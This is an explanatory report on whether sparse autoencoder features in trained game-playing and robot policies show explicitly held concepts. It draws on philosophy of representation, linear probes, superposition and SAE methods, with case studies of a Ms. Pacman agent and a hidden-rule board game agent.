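# Do sparse autoencoder features show that learned policies hold explicit concepts?

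## What would it mean for a trained agent to hold a concept explicitly?

A policy maps an agent's observations to its actions. In current game-playing agents and robots, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights until its actions earn reward or match recorded demonstrations. Nobody specifies which categories the network should use. A robot that closes its gripper at the right moment may have an internal state that represents "the object is between the fingers", or it may time the movement correctly without one. One way to look for such a state is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks the policy's internal activity into many components, called features, which a person can then try to label. Whether a feature that matches a concept shows that the policy holds the concept depends on what it means to hold one, which philosophers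 have debated since at least the 1970s.

A much-discussed example comes from Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1981), where he recalls the designer of a chess program criticising a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could usually expect to spend the game chasing that queen. Although the rival program represented a good deal explicitly, at many levels, Dennett reports that nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The early queen moves emerged from the program's other computations.

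Dennett was arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held, on Dennett's reading, that to believe something is to have a sentence of an inner code stored in one's head in the right way. Dennett thought this confused ascribing a belief with describing a system's internals. To ascribe a belief is to predict what a system will do, and we can ascribe the same belief to two programs with quite different internals. Even if hamsters turned out to make decisions as a good statistician would, Dennett saw no reason to expect formulae of probability theory inside them. He allowed that inner representations might still prove necessary for cognition. The chess program supports the narrower point that a description in terms of a concept can predict behaviour well even though no internal state corresponds to the concept.

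But the anecdote overlooks what a program can construct while it runs. Cummins (1986) points out in *Inexplicit Information* that a program's text may contain no line about queens while the running system still constructs the goal of deploying the queen, for instance by following a general rule to bring out whichever piece is currently rated highest. In a neural network, the weights, which stay fixed after training, correspond roughly to the program. What the network constructs as it runs shows up in its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer produces for a given input at a given position, so a search for explicitly held concepts is mostly a search through activations.

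### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett later distinguished three kinds of representation in "Styles of Mental Representation", a distinction that Spitzer (2016) sets out and defends in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is a physical item, stored in the system, that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation is whatever follows logically from the explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. A tacit representation is built into how the system works. A pocket calculator returns 4 for 2 + 2 without consulting any rule of arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules. If a calculator instead looked up sums in a stored table, the table's entries would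 be explicit representations.

Spitzer argues that the calculator's circuitry counts as a representation because it carries information about how to do arithmetic and has the function of carrying it. Cummins suggests that a chess system that merely executes the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" represents that instruction only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, stretch". Both agree that such a system contains no item for a later process to read, which is what matters for inspecting a network. When people contrast an explicit concept with implicit computation in a neural network, they usually mean processing that produces the right behaviour with no state for the concept, which is closer to what Dennett called tacit than to what he called implicit.

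Storage alone is a poor test of explicitness. A camera image of a robot's workspace contains, in some sense, the fact that the object is between the fingers, but that fact is spread over thousands of pixel values and takes work to extract. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that information is explicit for a system to the extent that the system can use it immediately, in an amount of time that does not grow with the size of the problem. For example, a system that reads binary numerals can determine whether a number is even from the last digit, however long the numeral, but it has to work through all the digits to determine whether the number is divisible by three. The string fixes both facts, but only the first is explicit in it for that system. Later work took up the contrast between this process view and a structural view, on which explicitness depends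 only on what is present in the system. *Explicitness with psychological ground*, a 1998 article in *Minds and Machines*, keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

Kirsh's criterion needs adjusting for neural networks. A feed-forward network takes the same number of steps for every input, so it computes everything in constant time. It is more useful to ask how many further layers of processing the network needs before it uses the information in a given activation.

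The standard tool for testing this is the linear probe, a classifier that searches for a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept. Each unit in the layer, a single neuron or channel, contributes one number to the activation, so a layer of 512 units yields a point in a 512-dimensional space. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, a fixed weighting of many units, rather than to any one unit. Activations then lie further along the direction when the concept applies. It is a separate and much stronger hypothesis that a network consists entirely of such directions, each with a meaning a person could state. Given activations **h** and labels for whether the concept applied, the probe learns weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score **w**·**h** + *b* is positive when the concept applies and negative when it does not.

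A linear probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, which is roughly what a single unit in the next layer can do. If the probe succeeds, the network could use the information in about one more step, so the information is close to explicit in Kirsh's sense, though the network may never use it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong view in the field that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict the property from the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, is more cautious. It notes that researchers have taken good probe accuracy to indicate the quality of a representation, its readability, or the extractability of the information, and that it is less clear than it seems which of these interpretations the accuracy supports.

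An activation can carry information about a concept without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure of information, mutual information, defined as *I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), which is the uncertainty about *X* minus the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Any statistical dependence between *X* and *Y* makes this greater than zero. A street map of Toronto therefore carries information about the streets, and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. Nobody navigating with the map uses the facts about ink, so Yetman concludes that the map does not represent them.

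### A criterion in three parts

In this report, a policy holds a concept explicitly if it meets three conditions. First, some internal state represents the concept across situations, including ones that were not in training. Second, later computation in the policy uses that state. Third, the state can be wrong, and when it is, the agent behaves according to the state rather than the actual situation.

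This is close to the account that Harding (2023) gives for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding's three criteria are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the system uses that information to perform a task, and that the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input. The two accounts differ mostly in how strong their requirements are.

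Harding judges whether a state carries information about a concept relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that this gives up much of what makes representations worth positing, because having a map of a city should help explain a trip between any two points in it, not only the trip under study. The requirement that a state keep tracking its concept in new situations is in line with Yetman's objection. A state that tracks "the object is between the fingers" only for the red block on the training table carries information about the concept in that setting but fails the requirement.

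The accounts agree that the agent must use the representation, but an agent can use a representation without using its content. In Yetman's example, someone mops up spilled milk with a map, and what the map depicts has no bearing on the cleaning. Likewise, if an experimenter deletes a state and the robot drops the block, the state had some effect, but that effect may have had little to do with the concept in its label. The test is whether changing the state changes behaviour in the way one would expect from its supposed content.

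The condition about error is the contested one. Yetman rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that accuracy by itself explains neither success nor failure. A driver who reads a perfect map upside down will fail reliably, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly. Both examples are sound objections to the claim that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure, but they are weaker objections to using error as a test. An agent that responds to a state will behave the same as one that responds directly to its surroundings, as long as the state is accurate. When the state and the surroundings disagree, the two agents will behave differently, and an experimenter can see which one the behaviour follows, regardless of whether the agent succeeds.

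An agent can hold a concept explicitly in this sense without being able to report it. Psychologists often use "explicit" only for what a subject can bring to consciousness or produce when prompted (see the reference entry *knowledge, explicit vs implicit*), but most policies that play games or move robot arms have no way to report anything.

### Three accounts of one competent agent

A hypothetical agent sees a maze from above and has to reach an exit, which is always in either the north-east or the south-west corner. The concept of interest is "the exit is in the north-east corner". The agent reaches the exit in every maze its designers try, and at least three quite different mechanisms could produce this success.

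One possibility is that the network represents the exit's location as an explicit variable. It would compute the location from the image, store it in some state, and plan its steps from that state. We would then expect a direction in activation space that separates mazes with a north-east exit from mazes with a south-west exit, even when the walls, the colours and the agent's position change. Overwriting the state with its south-west value should send the agent to the south-west corner by a sensible route from anywhere in the maze.

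Or the network may have stored a very large set of situation-action pairs, such as going left in one picture and up in another. Philosophers call this a look-up table. The internal states should then distinguish particular mazes and positions, and the states for two north-east mazes need have nothing in common beyond what the pictures already share. A flexible enough probe could still learn to sort the training mazes correctly by memorising them, but it would then do badly on new ones. Overwriting a state should produce the move that suits some other memorised position, which would look like nonsense in the agent's actual position.

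On the remaining account, the agent follows a procedure that has no variable for the concept. For example, it could walk while keeping a wall on its right. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, this eventually reaches either corner, and the network never needs to encode where the exit is. It needs states for "wall on the right" and "which way I am facing". Altering one of these states would cause a wrong turn, but no alteration would send the agent to a corner the experimenter chose. Cummins gives an everyday example, a set of directions to his house: two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon. Someone who follows them arrives even though they don't include his address, because much of the information is in the streets themselves.

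A probe can succeed even on a network that runs on a procedure. Cummins describes a program for diagnosing faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once the program is checking capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply is working, although nothing in memory records that fact. Similarly, if a robot policy has a fixed order of movements and starts its "now closing" stage only after a successful approach, activity in that stage would predict "the object is between the fingers" very well, but might only mark the stage. An accurate probe is therefore consistent with both the explicit-variable account and the procedure account. Their predictions differ when someone changes the state or when the usual order of events breaks down.

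The boundaries between the accounts are not perfectly sharp either, and real networks may well mix all three. Some critics of language models propose that these models work like tables with approximate matching, where a new input goes into the bucket of stored inputs it most resembles. Yetman replies that such buckets plausibly represent the features their inputs share. If one bucket held all and only the north-east mazes, old and new, and later steps depended on it, the table would have acquired an explicit variable. The boundary around procedures is also imprecise, because whether a shortcut counts as robust depends on the range of environments under discussion.

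Behaviour can rule out some explanations of what a model has learned. Yetman cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on transcripts of the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. They then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, and tested it on ordinary games. It still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, against 99.99 per cent for the original model. A table of memorised sequences could hardly do that. But the result does not show whether the model holds an explicit variable or follows a good procedure, and Yetman argues that behaviour alone never will. Suppose a driver picks up the children from a school she has never driven to from work. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. Failure would also be inconclusive, because she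 may have had a perfectly good map and met a closed road.

The three mechanisms can produce different actions outside the conditions of training, so the choice between the accounts has practical consequences. In an unfamiliar maze with a false exit painted in the south-west corner, an agent with an explicit variable may register the false exit and walk straight to it, a purposeful mistake that one could predict by reading the variable's state. The memorised table has no entry for the picture, so its output could be almost anything. The wall-follower ignores the false exit and finds the real one by a long route, but if it starts beside a free-standing block of wall, it will circle the block for ever, in a maze that the first agent would solve easily. Cummins makes the same observation about expert systems. A system that executes the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug" will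 make different errors from one that stores the fact that unplugged appliances don't start and has to reason from it, and the second will probably be slower. Anyone who wants to predict how a policy will fail on an unfamiliar table or under a changed rule needs to know which kind of mechanism it has, and they can't infer that from its success in training.

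## How does a sparse autoencoder turn an agent's activations into labelled features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of a network's activations from a few of them. It trains without labels, whereas a linear probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled. After training, people work out what each direction might stand for.

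### Superposition

Networks are hard to inspect because many units respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed an explanation. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may have use for far more features than that. It can fit more in if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The study trained very small networks to store features in too few dimensions. When many features were active at once, the networks stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. They stored additional features in overlapping directions when features were rarely active.

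Overlapping features interfere with each other, so reading one also picks up part of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-off features share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means the first feature is on, and a negative *h* means the second is. This fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each feature is on 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance here, however rare the features are, so a middling probe score doesn't show that the information is missing.

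Units can also respond to several features without any superposition. Suppose two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two units. Both units then respond to both features, although rotating the coordinates would separate the features completely.

### From activation to code and back

An SAE has one hidden layer, which is usually several times wider than the activation it reads. Researchers freeze the trained policy, record its activations, and train the SAE to output the same vector it receives. The encoder first computes a score for each of *m* features from the activation **h**:

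**s** = *E*(**h** − **b**) + **c**

Here *E* is a matrix of learned weights, and **b** and **c** are learned constants. The encoder then sets negative scores to zero, an operation known as ReLU, so that *z*ᵢ = max(0, *s*ᵢ). The resulting list of numbers is the code, and a feature fires when its number is above zero. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions **d**₁ to **d**ₘ, each weighted by its number in the code:

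**ĥ** = **b** + *z*₁ **d**₁ + *z*₂ **d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ **d**ₘ

In the L1-penalised version, training minimises

*L* = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the total feature strength multiplied by λ, a weight that the researcher chooses. Implementations often fix the length of the directions at 1, since training could otherwise reduce the second term by making the directions long and the code small, without changing the reconstruction.

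The TopK version keeps the *k* largest scores, sets the others to zero, and minimises ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² without a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK, a variant that *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies to robots, keeps the largest scores across a batch of activations, so it can assign more features to a complicated moment than to a simple one.

For example, a sparse autoencoder for two-dimensional activations could have three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: **d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The constants are zero, and the encoder scores an activation by its dot product with each direction. The activation (2, 0) gets the scores 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2**d**₁ = (2, 0), an exact reconstruction. The reconstruction is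 also exact when either of the other features is active alone, so three features fit into two dimensions.

The code (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, because the three directions sum to zero. Both codes therefore have the same reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty is lower for (2, 0, 0), which has a total strength of 2 rather than 5. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this as the general reason for sparsity: many dense codes rebuild an activation equally well, and requiring few active features rules most of them out. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which TopK avoids. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the first feature has strength 1.9 instead of the true 2.

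If the first feature is present at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activation is 2**d**₁ + **d**₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and the scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The second feature is missing from the code, and the reconstruction (1.5, 0) has a squared error of 0.75. Other encoder weights would recover this pair, but no encoder of this one-layer form recovers every pair. If all three features are present at equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present. The method therefore depends on features rarely occurring together.

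The choice between versions also affects which concepts an SAE can find in a given set of activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that a ReLU feature always fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from others. A TopK feature fires only when its score is among the *k* highest, so the region where it fires is more flexible, but a fixed *k* suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

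### Which activations to record

Researchers have to choose which layers of an agent's network to read, because features near the input may reflect little more than the image, and features near the output may reflect only the coming action. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, read layers near the middle, where they expect the network to represent the scene well.

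The position a vector comes from matters as much as its layer. Ahmed and colleagues study vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At every time step, each layer produces a separate vector for each token, which may be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. Ahmed and colleagues encode each token separately with a shared dictionary, so a feature's meaning depends partly on which token it fires at. A "gripper closing" feature that fires at an action token is better evidence of a decision than one that fires at an image patch. Policies with a separate module for generating actions need a separate SAE for each stream of vectors.

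Other studies use fewer activations. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps only those from the tokens at which a game-playing agent chooses its move. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) takes one vector per time step, from the last pass that produces part of the action. Another option is to average the activations from all the tokens in a time step and encode the average. This gives one code per step, but a feature present at only one of 50 tokens then contributes a fiftieth of its strength.

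The recorded episodes also limit which features the autoencoder can learn, because an agent produces activations only for the situations it encounters. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains a dictionary of 2,048 features on 500 robot runs to compare successes with failures. If every run had succeeded, states that arise only when a grasp slips would not have influenced the dictionary. Zhao points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if a robot always slows down just before it grasps, one direction may represent both.

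### What the objective rewards

The loss favours accurate reconstruction of the recorded activations with few active features, but doesn't measure how the policy uses those activations. Losing a signal that shifts an activation by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error, even if that signal decides whether the gripper closes. Losing a change in lighting that shifts the activation by 3 adds 9, so training will use features to represent it whether or not the policy responds to light.

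In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), a robot policy's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent when it received SAE reconstructions averaged over its action tokens, although the SAE explained more than 95 per cent of the variance. Tan and colleagues add a loss term that rewards codes that predict the agent's action scores. This gives behaviour some influence over the dictionary, but a code can predict an action without containing the variables the policy used to choose it.

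### Giving features names

Training produces a list of directions identified only by number. Researchers usually interpret a direction by collecting its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and describing what they have in common. This can reveal unexpected concepts, but it can also mislead. A feature's strong activations tend to occur on a few similar inputs, while its weak ones occur on many kinds, so a label based on the twenty strongest frames may fit only those frames.

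The alternative is to fix a list of concepts, label every time step, and score each feature against each label. Let *F* be the set of steps at which the feature fires and *C* the set at which the concept is true. Then

precision = |*F* ∩ *C*| / |*F*|

recall = |*F* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

Precision is the share of the feature's firings at which the concept is true. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires. Selectivity, how exclusively a feature is active when the concept is true, has several definitions. A convenient one compares the recall *r* with the rate *q* at which the feature fires when the concept is false:

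selectivity = (*r* − *q*) / (*r* + *q*)

It is 1 for a feature that fires only when the concept is true, and 0 for one that fires equally often whether the concept is true or false. The invented figures below cover 1,000 time steps, and "the gripper is about to close" is true at 100 of them.

| Feature | Firings, concept true | Firings, concept false | Precision | Recall | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
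| A | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Feature D is perfectly selective but misses 95 of the 100 closures, possibly because it responds to one particular episode. Feature C has perfect recall but carries no information because it is always on. Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If the gripper were about to close at half of all steps, feature B would have a precision of 0.90 without responding any differently.

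Ahmed and colleagues turn these measures into a naming rule. A feature counts as firing when it exceeds a set fraction of its highest recorded value, and the rule tries several fractions. The feature is named after the concept with the highest recall among those that reach minimum levels of precision and recall. It keeps the name only if the match reaches those levels again, with a precision of at least 0.9, on episodes not used to choose the name. They give the made-up example of a six-number code, (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5), for a robot reaching for a bowl. The active features stand for "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is off, so someone reading the code would expect the gripper to close too early.

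Researchers also score groups of features. Tan and colleagues group all features whose precision for a concept exceeds a threshold, and count an occurrence of the concept as covered if at least one of them fires. The group can then have high recall even when each feature fires on only a small share of the concept's occurrences. But the group also includes every member's false positives, so it can be much less precise than its individual features.

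### Detection, separation and approximation

A feature with a good score may still match a concept only loosely. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines this match precisely by treating a concept as a set of examples and a feature as the set of activations on which it fires. Learning a concept then means that the two sets match. The paper also allows groups of features, but a group fires only when all its members do, the opposite of Tan and colleagues' convention.

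They distinguish three strengths of learning:

- **Detection** requires the feature or group to fire on every example of the concept, apart from a set of probability zero. This is perfect recall, and feature C in the table achieves it.
- **Separation** also requires silence on every example in the data that falls outside the concept, so precision must be perfect as well.
- **Approximation** extends the comparison to the whole activation space, including regions where the data has no examples. The feature's region has to fit the concept up to a stated error, without taking in large stretches of empty space.

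Of the three, approximation comes closest to the requirement that an explicitly held concept keep its internal state in unfamiliar situations. Precision and recall on recorded episodes measure separation at best. Zhang and colleagues found a gap between separation and approximation in SAEs trained on a small language model, using the concept "begins with the letter b". A rule built from the features had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out words from the task but 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The features matched something closer to "has the letter near the start", and also fired on strings such as "getBean".

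The geometry also explains why a concept may have no feature of its own. One ReLU feature can separate a concept only if a flat boundary separates its examples from all others. A concept surrounded by others needs several boundaries. On one artificial dataset, the best single ReLU feature for such a concept scored 0.405, while seven features firing together scored 0.887. On photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the score rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five. Each of those features looked unselective alone, so a search through single features would have missed a usable representation.

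### Ms. Pacman

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2024) is an early application of sparse autoencoders to a game-playing agent trained from scratch. It studies one deep Q-network, a network that estimates how much score will follow each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. DuPlessie's network had fewer than 880,000 parameters and learned the arcade game Ms. Pacman over 20,000 games. It saw one frame at a time, had no memory, and chose among nine joystick positions. DuPlessie made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time to stop the network from memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

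The trained network then played another 20,000 games to generate data. The SAE took as input the activations of a 512-unit layer near the output, and had 2,048 features with *k* = 50. DuPlessie named features by hand, based on the frames that activated them and their effect on the choice of action. Feature 55 was active on 1.05 per cent of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it made the network less likely to turn back.

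Feature 1410 fired on 2.39 per cent of frames, when the player was losing its last life, wherever on the screen that happened. The game ignores the joystick at that point, so DuPlessie concludes that the network formed the concept even though it brought no benefit in training. That conclusion is doubtful. A deep Q-network learns to predict future score, which is zero after the last life is lost, so recognising those frames would make its predictions more accurate. The frames also show a distinctive death animation, and the feature could respond to that animation without representing what it means for the game.

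A follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026), repeated the procedure with 24 networks, whose average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. DuPlessie used how often features fired to predict which would be interpretable. Most of those features were, but a large minority were not. Feature 748 fired on 7.97 per cent of frames, most strongly as the player left the bottom-right corner with a power-up, and it discouraged moving down or right. Feature 63 fired both when the player was on the way to a power-up and when a ghost was close enough to eat. DuPlessie found it puzzling that the SAE had not used a separate feature for each situation, since it had plenty to spare. The feature pushed the player to the right in both situations, and a layer so close to the output may not distinguish between them.

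There were spare features because 70 to 85 per cent of each dictionary was dead, meaning that those features never fired in 2,500 test games. Earlier work on language models had found 10 to 50 per cent dead in some cases, even when features that almost never fire were counted as dead. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, fewer than 512 features were live, less than one for each unit in the layer. This fits poorly with the idea that an SAE unpacks many features from few units. Having fewer live features also means that each fires more often on average. If 80 per cent are dead, about 410 are live, and with 50 active in each code, the average live feature fires on about 12 per cent of frames. DuPlessie considers features that fire on more than roughly 10 per cent of frames unlikely to be interpretable, although many individual features fired less often than that.

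Some of the dead features may result from how the autoencoder was trained. The reconstruction loss doesn't adjust a TopK feature that is never in the top *k*, so the feature tends to stay dead. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot policies, adds a second loss that trains unused features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

The best-playing networks tended to have a moderate number of live features, and those with very few or very many did worse. A quadratic curve accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in score (*p* = 0.015). DuPlessie suggests that the SAEs may be capturing something like the true number of features the game requires. That reading is tentative, because there were only 24 networks and two-thirds of the variation was unexplained. Each SAE also trained on its own agent's games, and an agent that dies early sees fewer situations, which could by itself reduce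 the number of live features.

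## Does an agent that infers a hidden rule have a feature for that rule?

Most of the Ms. Pacman features matched situations visible on the screen. A hidden rule is a harder test because the agent can't see it and can only infer it from which of its moves succeed. Tan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study an agent that does this in a small board game. They found features that closely match the agent's choices of piece and bucket, but they did not test whether any feature represents the rule.

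### Two rules and one agent

*The Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) presents a game designed so that an experimenter can change the hidden rule and leave everything else the same. The board is a six-by-six grid with a bucket at each corner, and it holds pieces of various shapes and colours. A player drags pieces into buckets. If the rule permits the move, the piece leaves the board, and otherwise it stays where it was. The goal is to clear the board in as few moves as possible.

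Tan and colleagues used two rules, both of which depend only on shape:

| Shape | Bucket under R1 | Bucket under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape has the same bucket under both rules, so a move that is right under one is wrong under the other. Of the 16 possible pairs of shape and bucket, four are right under R1, four are right under R2, and eight are always wrong. One attempt at any of the eight pairs that are right under one rule reveals the rule, whether or not the move succeeds. For example, the rule is R1 if bucket 3 accepts a triangle or bucket 2 rejects one.

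Tan and colleagues' study is a good test because the rule changes from episode to episode. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, studied how agents learn particular rules and whether training on one rule helps with the next. An agent trained on a single rule can store it in its weights. Tan and colleagues, however, froze the weights before recording any episodes, and each episode used one of the two rules at random, without a label. Anything in the agent that distinguishes R1 from R2 must therefore be in its activations.

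The agent is a six-layer transformer whose activations are vectors of 256 numbers. Its input gives the board, move and outcome of up to eight earlier rounds, followed by the current board. This history includes rejected moves, whereas the agents of Mathew and colleagues saw only successful past moves. The agent then outputs a piece's horizontal coordinate, its vertical coordinate and a bucket, in that order, each at its own marker token.

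The agent first learned to imitate the successful moves in script-generated episodes. By the end of this stage, it picked a legal piece 99.97 per cent of the time but chose the same bucket as the script only 57.6 per cent of the time. It then trained with reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes, losing reward for rejected moves.

The trained agent tends to try one mapping and switch if the first move fails. In one example under R1, it put a triangle in bucket 2, which was wrong, then put a triangle in bucket 3 and continued correctly. Under R2, the same first move is correct. Even an ideal player guesses wrong at the start of half the episodes, so its error rate is 0.5 rejected moves per nine accepted ones, or about 0.056.

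The agent's opening move doesn't require deliberate hypothesis testing, though Tan and colleagues describe it as a probe of one hypothesis. Every useful opening move has an even chance of success and reveals the rule whether it succeeds or fails, so an agent that optimised only its next move would play the same way.

The agent could also play this well without any state for the rule, by memorising what to do with each shape after each informative outcome. Eight useful pairs can each succeed or fail, and any of four shapes can come next, so it would need 64 stored responses, plus four for the opening move. With a rule variable, it would need only 24 associations in place of the 64: 16 from outcomes to the rule, and eight from the rule and a shape to a bucket. But a network with more than a million weights could easily store all 64 responses.

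Experiments on other hidden tasks suggest that performance alone can't show whether a model represents the hidden rule explicitly. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary transformers with modified ones that had to compress the examples into a short summary before answering a query. The summaries captured the hidden task variable, but the two designs performed about equally well, even under conditions that differed from training. This was partly because the rest of the modified network often used the summary poorly.

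### What the features matched

Tan and colleagues recorded activations at the three marker tokens, and their loss adds the action-prediction term to the L1-penalised version:

*L* = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + β(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ) + α‖*G*(**z**) − **ℓ**‖²

The vector **ℓ** holds the agent's action scores, or logits, and *G* is a linear map that predicts them from the code. The weight of the extra term, α, was 0.1. One of the reported features is number 8720, so the dictionary is at least 34 times as wide as the activations.

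They scored the features against eight concepts, four for the shape of the piece that the agent chose and four for the bucket. For each concept, they measured the recall of the group of features whose precision reached a threshold τ, then averaged that recall over thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98 to get a normalised area under the curve (nAUC). If the agent chooses each bucket about a quarter of the time, a feature that fires at random has a precision of 0.25, so a feature can meet the lowest thresholds with precision only slightly above chance. The results come from 10,000 held-out activations.

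| Concepts | nAUC | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Group precision at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

A bucket group has a precision of 0.513, even though every feature in it is at least 80 per cent precise, because the features overlap heavily where they are right and much less where they are wrong. Suppose four features each fire 100 times and are right 80 times. If all four are right on the same 80 decisions but wrong on different ones, the group fires on 80 + 4 × 20 = 160 decisions and is right on half of them. If the features were also right on different decisions, the group's precision would stay at 80 per cent.

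If the agent chooses a bucket a quarter of the time, perfect recall with a precision of 0.513 means that the bucket's group is on for 0.25/0.513, or about 49 per cent, of all decisions. The group is correctly on for 25 per cent of all decisions and wrongly on for about 24 per cent, which is about 32 per cent of the decisions that involve another bucket. On an average decision, about two of the four bucket groups are on, and one of them is wrong.

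For the shapes, the same calculation gives a group of features that fails to fire on about a fifth of its own decisions but fires on only 10 per cent of the others. The buckets score far higher than the shapes on nAUC because it doesn't count false firings. On F1, which counts both kinds of error, the shapes score higher, at about 0.75 compared with 0.68 for the buckets. These figures treat the average of four groups as one typical group. How strongly the features fire may separate right from wrong groups better than whether they fire at all, and Tan and colleagues show strengths for a few example decisions.

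A dictionary of this size also makes high recall easier to reach, because some rarely firing features will pass the threshold by luck. Scoring the colour of the chosen piece in the same way would be a useful check. Neither rule depends on colour, so a high score for it would suggest that the method finds matches for almost any visible property.

### A look-up table would score higher

The eight scored concepts are parts of the agent's action, and the rule is not among them. The activations come from the tokens at which the agent produces that action, when the network must already hold its choice of bucket in a form that its output layer can read. The extra loss term favours codes that preserve that choice, so almost any competent agent would probably show near-perfect recall for buckets. Training a second autoencoder with α = 0 would show how much the extra term contributes.

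Suppose an agent plays from a memorised table, and an autoencoder finds one feature for each useful pair, such as "triangle to bucket 2". That feature has perfect precision for both "triangle" and "bucket 2". Each shape and each bucket belongs to exactly two useful pairs, so if the agent makes only useful moves, eight such features give perfect recall and perfect group precision on all eight concepts, at every threshold. These scores would be higher than those Tan and colleagues report, even though there is no feature for the rule.

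The individual features they present are conjunctions of this kind. One fires most strongly when the agent opens an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. Feature 8720 fires most strongly when the agent sends squares to bucket 2 and the rule is R1. These descriptions are based on the 64 strongest activations of each feature, so weaker activations may not fit them.

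The published activation strengths support the same conclusion. When the agent tried a triangle in bucket 2, the strongest activation was 3.92 in both the "triangle" and "bucket 2" groups. On the next move, a triangle to bucket 3, the strongest activation was 1.92 in both the "triangle" and "bucket 3" groups. The most likely explanation is that, in each case, a single feature for that shape and bucket together belongs to both groups.

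If the circle feature fires only on opening moves, it distinguishes a guess from a move that the agent has evidence for, so it reflects the history as well as the action. But a lookup table with an entry for "no history yet" would produce that feature too.

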